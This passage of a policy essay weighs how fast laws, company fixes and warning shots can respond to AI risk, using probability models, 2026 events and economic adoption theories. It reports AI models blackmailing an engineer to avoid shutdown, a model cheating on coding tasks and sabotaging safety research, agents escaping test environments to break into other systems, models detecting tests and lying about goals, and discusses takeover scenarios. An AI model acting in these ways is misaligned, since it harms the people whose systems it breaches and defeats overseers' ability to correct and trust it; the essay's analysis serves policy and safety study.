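The state laws mostly produce information. They should help people notice a danger sooner and agree about it, but they don't in themselves make a model safer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei defends starting with such laws. He says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules. Under his proposal, independent testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block the release of a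 model that failed.

Amodei worries that the steps governments are now taking are "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. He runs a company that such rules would affect, but the timetable suggests that, if anything, he understates the lag. New York's and Illinois's laws start half a year after his essay, and the first Illinois audits come at least a year after that. He says measures of this kind are no longer sufficient. Time horizons are also growing about tenfold a year, so governments that are a year behind are writing rules for much weaker systems.

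A faster law has a much better chance of arriving before the point of no return. If the point of no return has the same chance of arriving each month until it does, and an even chance of arriving within m months, then a law that takes exactly t months arrives first with probability 2^(−t/m). The two forecasts used earlier put m at 13 and 48 months. A new law as slow as the EU's would have a 3 percent chance of being in time under the first forecast and a 40 percent chance under the second. For a law that took two years, the chances would be 28 and 71 percent. These figures assume that each law would work fully from its first day.

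### The withdrawal of June 2026

Governments can act much faster than this. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it therefore had to switch the models off for everyone, which it did that night.

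According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cybersecurity. The firm called the order the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written support for its position. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) reported in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* that officials eased the ban in late June and lifted it on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the standoff had settled into "a fragile truce".

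If the weakness was serious, the order took only hours to stop attackers from exploiting it. Under New York's law, a company will have three days just to report an incident. The order may also have led to a repair, since the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says officials lifted it after Anthropic added safeguards. Officials were able to reverse the order in less than three weeks, while legislators can take years to correct a bad law.

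The speed came partly from skipping the second stage. Anthropic and the government never publicly agreed on how serious the danger was. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it wasn't immediately clear which changes had satisfied officials, so the case couldn't show other developers what they had to do. The order was also badly matched to the problem, because it restricted people by nationality when the concern was a faulty safeguard. As a result, every customer lost access. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban "chaotic."

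Earlier that month President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that the president could not lawfully have required licenses without authority from Congress. Yet on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), which reported this, warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. Officials reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created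 a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

Acting without agreement can cause delays later, as it did with the dams. Congress passed the 1972 law in less than six months without settling whether the federal government or the states should do the inspections, and that dispute delayed inspections for more than five years. A licensing system that depends on unpublished terms and the current administration's wishes could be just as hard to sustain.

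The June order also depended on unusual conditions. The government could use an existing power against a single American company that ran the models on computers it controlled. The same order would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

International agreement is usually slower. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The UN set up a group to draft an ozone convention in 1981, governments signed it four years later, and they agreed on limits two years after that, according to the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*. A year might be enough for a general agreement like the ozone convention, which countries could strengthen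 afterward. Binding limits with inspectors would be much harder to negotiate in that time, particularly while governments disagree about the danger.

### How fast is technical safety research?

Companies can fix some faults in their own models without waiting for a law. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. Its own Claude 4 models, released that May, were among them. By November, when it released Claude Opus 4.5, the company had substantially improved its models' behavior, completing all four stages in about six months.

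In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic did it. They think the main cause of the blackmail was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, while the blackmail happened when a model was using software tools on its own. Without relevant training, the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

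The researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI in situations like the test, where it could have misbehaved but did not. This only reduced the average rate of misbehavior on three tests from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3 percent. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1 percent.

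A less obvious remedy produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data. The researchers trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI, which had no tools and no dilemma of its own, gave thoughtful advice. That model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. In another experiment, the researchers used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, together with stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

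This is progress on a failure that had appeared in models across the industry, and it shows that good behavior can sometimes spread well beyond the training examples. But the failure still occurred 19 percent of the time, and most of these experiments used older models. Training directly on situations like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who relied on it would have a model that looked safer and a test that no longer detected the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

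Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was still concerned about this. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His assessment is consistent with the earlier results, in which Kutasov and colleagues found some methods that generalize. Neither gives developers a way to predict how a model will behave in a situation they have not tested.

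The response time depends on the kind of problem. A company may need only a few months to fix a specific fault that it can reproduce and measure. The general problem behind it can take much longer. Reward hacking, for example, has been a problem for at least ten years.

### Does AI speed up safety work as much?

AI already does a large part of some safety research. Claude wrote the dilemmas for Kutasov and colleagues, drafted the advice and then revised it to fit the constitution. The revision mattered most, since the rate of misbehavior was 19 percent without it and about 1 percent with it. Writing and revising thousands of such conversations by hand would have taken far longer. Where researchers can measure success, as they could here and when Anthropic tested AI agents as safety researchers, there is no obvious reason why AI should help safety work less than it helps other research.

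Much safety work is harder to measure. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic covers well-specified tasks, and safety has no accepted index from which to calculate a similar figure. The available evidence suggests that safety work speeds up less. METR found that models are poor at designing new tests for AI, which is a central part of safety research. Someone also has to judge whether a good test result will hold in situations nobody has tried.

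Suppose AI does the easily checked part of any project ten times as fast and doesn't speed up the rest. If 90 percent of capability work is easy to check, a project that took ten months now takes 1.9. If only half of safety work is easy to check, a ten-month safety project still takes 5.5 months. With the same tools, capability research has become more than five times as fast, and safety research less than twice as fast. The percentages are invented. A company could also make up some of the difference by moving people and computers to safety.

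Safety researchers also need AI assistants they can trust, and they can't take that for granted. One Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then sometimes tried to sabotage safety research. A capability team can often tell from a benchmark score whether its AI did the job, but a safety team has to check whether the AI left something out. If the team uses another AI to do this, it has to check that AI's work too.

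## Will there be a usable warning?

Congress acted on dam safety only after dam failures had killed hundreds of people. Governments could treat AI the same way and wait for a warning shot, an event that is harmful or alarming but not irreversible and that reveals a larger danger. That would work only if the warning came before the point of no return, people recognized it, and enough time remained to put a safeguard in place.

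### The odds of a warning in time

Suppose that warnings arrive at a constant rate w and the point of no return at a constant rate λ, and that a safeguard takes exactly T years once a warning has started the work. The chance that a warning comes first and the safeguard is then ready in time is

P(success) = w/(w + λ) · e^(−λT).

If there are two warnings a year and λ is 0.25 a year, the probability that a warning comes before the point of no return is 2/2.25, or 89 percent. A response that takes three years then has a 47 percent chance of finishing in time. The chance of both is 42 percent.

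| Assumption | Warning comes first | Response then finishes in time | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 89% | 47% | 42% |
| Four warnings a year | 94% | 47% | 44% |
| People recognize one warning in four | 67% | 47% | 31% |
| Response takes 18 months | 89% | 69% | 61% |
| λ is 0.5 a year | 80% | 22% | 18% |
| λ is 0.125 a year | 94% | 69% | 65% |

More frequent warnings would hardly help. Even if one arrived every day, the chance of success could not rise above 47 percent, because the response would still take three years. Temporary precautions can help much more. If developers halved the hazard rate only while the safeguard was being built, the chance of success would be 61 percent, the same as if they halved the construction time.

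If people wait to be sure, dismissing the first two warnings as flukes and acting on the third, the chance of a usable warning falls to 33 percent.

The formula assumes that a warning is no evidence of how close the danger is. But the most alarming incidents may come from the most capable systems, which are also the most dangerous. If λ has doubled to 0.5 by the time the first warning arrives, the chance of success is 20 percent instead of 42. Some dangers may also come without warning.

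### Smoke without an alarm

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke, compared with 10 percent of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. In five of eight groups of three students, nobody reported it, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. People were looking to one another for a sign of alarm while trying to appear calm.

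Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, uses this experiment to explain what fire alarms do. A ringing alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He predicted that there would never be such an alarm for artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). There would be signs that it was coming, but people could always dispute what they meant.

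One of his reasons is that even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. People outside the leading project know even less. Another reason is that each achievement can be explained away afterward. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned mostly that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence.

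Yudkowsky also describes asking a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two answered tentatively. One said no system would reach 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding on which the best result was then between 50 and 60 percent. Within months, a new paper reported up to 70 percent.

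These stories show that confident experts can be badly wrong, but Yudkowsky chose them because the experts were wrong. He acknowledges that people also said flight was decades away when it was. He argues that the experts would have felt equally sure in both cases.

Yudkowsky's prediction has had mixed results. By 2026 the heads of AI companies were saying in public that AI might soon automate AI research, so the fear of looking foolish no longer keeps people quiet. He had allowed for this, writing that the signs might become blatant enough to overcome the embarrassment very soon before the end. That makes the prediction hard to test, because nobody knows how near the end is. He was right that the evidence would remain open to argument. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, see the same progress as the companies and still expect decades of adjustment.

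A commenter on the essay pointed out that people also obey fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. The equivalent for AI would be to agree in advance which event triggers which action and who decides that the event has happened.

### Near misses that reassure

A warning that comes as a near miss can make people less careful. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. They rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Those who knew felt safer, though they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

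The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. If a tree stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner can conclude that the house is well protected or that it was nearly destroyed. In *Close encounters*, Robin Dillon, one of the two researchers, calls the first a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this.

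A frightening near miss may not make people more careful than they would have been without one. According to *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American workplace health association, people who hear about a "vulnerable" near miss, one that almost became a disaster, take precautions about as often as people who have heard of no near miss at all. If so, describing an incident in alarming terms may only cancel out the false reassurance that near misses can give. In a later experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who learned of a harmless near miss became more optimistic in general, but their appetite for risk stayed the same, which suggests that the reassurance comes from optimism.

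AIHA overstates this research by calling it unequivocal. Most of the experiments asked individuals about imaginary situations, and studies of real behavior have more mixed results. Dillon cites a study of South Carolina residents who evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary trip played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to evacuate again. According to *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, some studies found that a near miss made farmers more cautious, and others found the opposite.

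A near miss is reasonable grounds for some reassurance, because it is evidence that disaster does not always follow. But it is a mistake to forget that it is also evidence of how often the dangerous situation arises. Suppose people think that a certain kind of incident happens once in ten years and has a 50 percent chance of ending in disaster, for an expected 0.05 disasters a year. If three incidents then happen in one year and all end harmlessly, people might reasonably lower the chance of disaster per incident to 20 percent. But if there are now three incidents a year, the expected number of disasters has risen to 0.6 a year, twelve times as many as before.

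Repeated false reassurance could also make a long series of warnings useless. If people have a 50 percent chance of recognizing the first warning, and each one they ignore halves their chance of recognizing the next, they have a 29 percent chance of never recognizing any, however many arrive.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, nine days apart, that AI agents had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' computer systems. These incidents are the closest thing so far to a test of whether people respond to a warning shot from AI.

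Anthropic was slow to notice its own incidents. According to Lowenstein's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's analysis, the company began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six affected runs across three incidents. (Anthropic's own later assessment, mentioned earlier, covers four.) An AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the incidents to between April and July. So the first warning apparently went unnoticed in the company's records for up to four months, among test runs of which only about one in 23,500 was affected.

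The OpenAI case can be read as either kind of near miss. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained the intrusion on its own, which suggests the defenses worked. But OpenAI didn't connect the activity to its own tests until days later, so it didn't know what its models were doing at the time.

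OpenAI also had the kind of trigger a drill requires. Its safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Nolan writes that several outside experts thought the incident might have crossed that level, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. OpenAI can leave the question open because it decides for itself whether the level has been reached.

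Both companies immediately paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), and OpenAI also shut down the unreleased model involved and restricted access to it. The companies made these decisions themselves and could reverse them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Pacing means deliberately moderating how fast more capable AI is developed. The statement warns that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems." It says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but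 they do not ask for a slowdown now.

The signers included Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatures by August 2. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a rough estimate that about 10 percent of employees at Anthropic, 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google DeepMind had signed. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed or never considered it.

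Mowshowitz thinks the modest request was wise, because people who disagree about how large the danger is can still agree to prepare. Soares thinks the wording hides the danger. He argues that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, officials would close it at once, and the engineers would not begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it could bring. Both have a point, since the cautious wording probably attracted signatures but also committed the signers to very little.

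The statement came a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but the disclosure may not have caused it. The text does not mention the break-ins. It is mainly about automated research, and Anthropic had already written in June that the world lacked tools for pacing it. There is better evidence that the incidents changed individual opinions. One OpenAI employee who signed the statement said recent events had shown that alignment needed more resources than people had thought. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI might now need to stop and fix severe problems, which he had not thought before the incident.

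But other companies were pressing governments not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Microsoft organized a letter opposing such restrictions, dated July 24, and 235 companies signed it. According to Willison, the companies argued that closed models are not inherently safe either, because they can be breached or can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." Someone who already held that view could have taken OpenAI's disclosure as support for it.

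### Statements and binding rules

On September 3, five legislators behind the frontier AI laws of New York, Illinois and California called the incidents a warning shot. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they urged the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement that outsiders could verify, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The people best placed to write new rules were therefore asking for voluntary action, but no company thinks it can risk slowing down alone, as Axios had reported in July in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

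On September 8 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives," and his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

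Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI. Giving up that money is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared that competition would force it to cut corners later. He thought the incidents had made the danger evident, but he finally left because of the pressure to win combined with the difficulty of monitoring better models. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

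Two weeks later, Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in TIME that governments should prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot (Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). If the incidents of 2026 were the first warning, the earlier formula gives a three-year response that starts now a 47 percent chance of being in time. Waiting for a second warning lowers this to 42 percent if warnings come twice a year, and to 24 percent if they come once every four years. The formula does not estimate whether a prohibition would work.

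European regulators may go further than any of these statements. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. The Next Web had reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The incidents prompted the inquiry, but the Commission's powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research of this kind.

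| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| July | Companies pause some tests and add monitoring | None, a company can reverse it |
| July 28 | "Pacing the Frontier" | None |
| September 3 | State legislators request a pacing agreement | None |
| September 8 | Coxon resigns | None |
| September 9 | Sanders promises a bill | Only if Congress passes it |
| September 23 | Miotti calls for a prohibition | None |
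| December 4 | Report of planned European investigations | Could lead to fines or limits on sale |

By early December, none of these responses had become a new binding rule. Even the faster state laws took about two years, so it is too soon to conclude that people wasted the warning. But if λ is 0.25 a year, every four and a half months of delay carries about a 9 percent chance of passing the point of no return.

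### The first critical attempt

The agents of 2026 could break into a company's systems, but they could not overpower humanity. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that lessons from such agents may not carry over to systems powerful enough to do so. Researchers can make many mistakes with weak systems and learn from each one. The first system able to overpower people is the first real test of whether safeguards hold against such a system, and if they fail, nobody gets to try again. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but can't reach for repairs once it is in space.

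Conditions change once a system could take over, because it then has options that weaker systems lack. Irving pointed out that today's models could not have taken over, so it is little reassurance about stronger ones that they haven't tried. Coxon says that models already detect when someone is testing them, and that working with this is "just a daily fact."

Better results on weak systems are then of limited use. Suppose a safeguard that works on weak systems has a 60 percent chance of also working on a system that could overpower people. Improving its reliability on weak systems from 90 to 99 percent raises the overall chance of success only from 54 to 59 percent. Several companies may also each make a first attempt. If four companies each build such a system, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of controlling it, the chance that all four succeed is 66 percent, unless the first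 success helps prevent later failures.

Supporters of gradual deployment accept that the critical attempt has to succeed the first time, but argue that people can still learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this point in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). OpenAI has long defended releasing a series of gradually stronger models on similar grounds, so that people can find problems while the stakes are low.

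In the favorable case, each model is only a little more capable than the last. Developers restrict what a new model can do, watch how it fails, correct the failures, and use older models that they understand better to check its work. The lessons have to carry over only one small step at a time. If the chance that they carry over is 97 percent per step, and only the last three steps involve systems that could overpower people, the chance of getting through all three is 91 percent. There may also be no sharp point at which systems become able to overpower people, because that depends partly on people's defenses, which AI can also strengthen.

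The incidents of 2026 partly support this reply. They exposed weak containment and poor monitoring while the consequences were still limited, and both companies could start fixing them. But one of the models in OpenAI's incident was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Gradual release gives the public no experience with the models a company keeps for itself, which may be the most capable.

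The steps may also be large. Bensinger and colleagues point out that Go programs went from never beating a professional to never losing to one in about a year. Go is an extreme case because it has fixed rules and an unambiguous score. But a company that automated its own research could also move through several steps before anyone had finished studying the first.

The strongest objection to gradual deployment is that warnings might stop because a model has learned to hide its behavior. Suppose a developer sees two incidents a year, introduces a fix, and then has a year without any. Before that year, the developer thought it equally likely that the fix had worked, that it had failed and incidents would continue as before, or that it had taught the model to hide its behavior. If the fix had failed, there would be only a 14 percent chance of a year without incidents, so the probability that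 it failed drops from 33 to 6 percent. The other two possibilities each rise to 47 percent, and more years without incidents would not help the developer tell them apart.

Much therefore depends on whether AI systems lie badly enough to be caught before they learn to lie well. Some evidence suggests that they do. Researchers caught the Claude model that lied about its real goal because they could read its reasoning. Developers can use this kind of warning only as long as models reason in a form that people can read and that reasoning matches what the models do.

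## Is it better to act early or to wait for evidence?

Governments could answer the incidents of 2026 with strict rules now, or wait until they know more about the danger. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in Britain, described this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. Once they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission early in the twentieth century thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they raised from unpaved roads. By the time people understood the damage from crashes and exhaust fumes, they had built their towns around driving.

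This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge's own answer was to limit the damage from mistakes. He wanted societies to prefer technologies that they could introduce in small steps and correct as they learned.

Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in the 2026 edition of their safety report. AI improves quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. AI presents both halves of Collingridge's dilemma at once. Researchers know a good deal about the models of 2024, but nobody can take back the copies people have downloaded. They know little about the models of 2028, which companies could still decide not to build.

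### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, explained why comparing average costs and benefits isn't enough when a decision is irreversible. Someone who builds on a wild valley can't restore it after learning how valuable it was, whereas someone who leaves it alone can still build next year. Keeping the choice open therefore has value in itself, which economists call option value.

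A hypothetical new AI system would earn 10 in this period and 20 in the next, but it has a 20 percent chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + 20 − 0.2 × 100 | 10 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 0.8 × 20 | 16 |
| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 20 − 0.2 × 100 | 0 |
| Wait for a test that detects 40% of dangerous systems | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 0.6 × 80 | 6.4 |
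| Use a tenth of it now, deploy the rest if safe | 1 − 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 20 | 15 |
| The same trial, if any use at all risks the whole loss | 1 + 20 − 0.2 × 100 | 1 |

Waiting is the best choice if it reveals whether the system is dangerous, even though it gives up 10. If waiting reveals nothing, deploying now is better, because the danger will be just as large next period and the first 10 will be lost. If the test detects only some dangerous systems, waiting is better only when it detects more than 62.5 percent of them.

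The last two rows concern dangers that people can discover only by using the system. If the harm grows with use, as it does with bad medical advice or automated fraud, a small trial is nearly as good as a perfect test. But a system capable of taking over might need only one copy to do so, so a small trial could be as dangerous as a full release. Developers can experiment with weaker systems to limit the possible loss, but the earlier dispute over whether the lessons carry over to stronger ones applies here too.

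### Rules that are hard to repeal

A temporary ban preserves option value only if governments lift it once the technology proves safe. In the example, a ban that always ends on time is worth 16. If it has a 50 percent chance of staying in force anyway, it is worth 8, and deploying now is better. The two choices are equally good when that chance is 37.5 percent.

Bans and regulations can remain after the reasons for them are gone, because people come to depend on them too. Officials build careers on enforcing them, and established companies may like that the rules protect them from new competitors. So an early rule can be hard to reverse for some of the same reasons as an early deployment.

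The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a broader objection to the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against a possible harm before they have proof of it. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that the strong form of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A government that blocks nuclear power may get more pollution from coal. A regulator that holds back a drug until it is certain the drug is safe may let patients die of the disease. He says people think the principle gives clear advice because they notice some of the risks and overlook the others.

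Sunstein's objection defeats any rule that simply tells people to avoid risk, including the risk of a slower search for cures. It has less force against the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment, which says only that governments shouldn't use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Its weakness is that people still have to decide which measures are cost-effective. Sunstein supports a narrower principle for catastrophes, under which governments give special weight to the worst outcomes while counting what the precautions cost.

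Legislators can also make rules easier to change. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that regulators of new technologies plan from the start to revise their rules as they learn. An expiry date is a simple way to do this, although a safeguard can then lapse when people need it. The export order of June 2026 shows that governments can reverse some measures within weeks. Even a bad law that lasts twenty years is less permanent than extinction, because a country can repeal it and recover much of what it lost.

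### Learning by waiting

Economists have built several models of how fast to adopt a technology that may be dangerous. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may lead to a disaster. If it does, some industries that have switched can't go back, and the more capable the technology is by then, the greater the damage.

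Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about this simply as time passes, however many industries have switched. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then every quiet year is good news, and μ falls at the rate

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

In the paper's numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent, and a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent.

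They prove that society should adopt the technology gradually, beginning with the industries where it would do the least damage. In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 percent. Society should therefore adopt a better technology more slowly, for two reasons. Faster growth makes a later disaster more damaging. It also puts more of the technology's value in the distant future, so a short delay gives up a smaller share of that value. The result reverses where the possible damage is small enough that an industry would want to keep using the technology even after a disaster.

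Without regulation, companies adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage. High-risk industries may also adopt it before low-risk ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. They suggest that governments let low-risk industries adopt AI freely and make high-risk ones wait.

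The figures of 40 and 60 years depend on the assumption that a disaster would typically take two decades to appear, so they are not a timetable for AI. The model is also about adoption across the economy, so it doesn't cover dangers inside a developer's laboratory.

### Learning by using

Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, accepts most of this reasoning but changes the assumption about learning. He contrasts "lab learning", which needs only time, with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. His model has two periods, and the chance of discovering a harm in the first equals the share of the technology that society adopts.

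Working through the model with a benefit of 1 per period, a possible damage of 4 per period and no discounting gives these best choices for the first period:

| Chance of harm | Can society reverse adoption? | No learning | Learning by doing | Lab that finds half of all harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Yes | Adopt fully | Adopt fully | Adopt fully |
| 20% | No | Adopt fully | Adopt two-thirds | Wait |
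| 28% | Yes | Wait | Adopt fully | Wait |
| 28% | No | Wait | Adopt about 43% | Wait |

If the technology has a 28 percent chance of being harmful, adopting it loses 0.12 on average in the first period. But full adoption reveals whether it is harmful, so society has a 72 percent chance of gaining 1 in the second period and can stop if the technology turns out to be harmful. A pessimist should therefore adopt early to find out. When society can't reverse its choice, an optimist should adopt only partly, and a pessimist should still adopt to some extent.

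Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to computer security, which fit his assumption well. A short test might show that AI demotivates students and miss the later gains from personal tutoring. A new social media algorithm could look harmless in a laboratory and still change how millions of people behave. He adds that spending to reduce harm after it appears, such as on better cybersecurity, can partly replace learning about the harm in advance.

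Gans's case for early adoption is much weaker when the first discovery could be fatal, because his model assumes that someone survives to use what was learned in the first period. Researchers can also learn more about some AI dangers from laboratory tests than his division suggests, since they found emergent misalignment without releasing the AI model to anyone.

### A speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo (2026) study a company that can expand a technology but never shrink it. The company learns both by expanding and as time passes. It may know more than the regulator about the danger. It also cares less than society does about the harm, or gains more from success.

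One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may expand the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. The regulator sets the cap at the pace it would choose if it were in charge of the expansion and had only its own information. The company may expand more slowly.

They first prove that this rule gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and whichever of these preferences it has. The main idea is that a company has a reason to expand up to the cap unless it knows something worrying. If a company that counts only half of the harm still holds back, then society, which counts all of it, would want the company to hold back too. So the regulator does at least as well as it would by running the technology itself. They also prove that the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would never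 have a reason to abandon halfway through. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they found that rules without such a guarantee can do very badly if the company learns in an unfavorable way.

The theorems show what form a rule should take, but a regulator still needs to know where to set it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should decide this and how anyone would monitor and enforce the cap. Their regulator has to assign a probability to the danger, and experts disagree widely about that probability. The model also has only one company and no foreign rival, so the theorems don't cover what happens when a competitor ignores the limit.

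Koh and Sanguanmoo think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models was premature. They write that stronger models have not caused significant harm and that building them has taught people a great deal. The point about learning is strong, because researchers could not have studied the behavior of models that didn't exist. The absence of significant harm is weaker evidence. If the years since the letter carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, a pause would look unnecessary in hindsight 95 times out of 100, whether or not the risk had been worth taking.

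### When should researchers do safety work?

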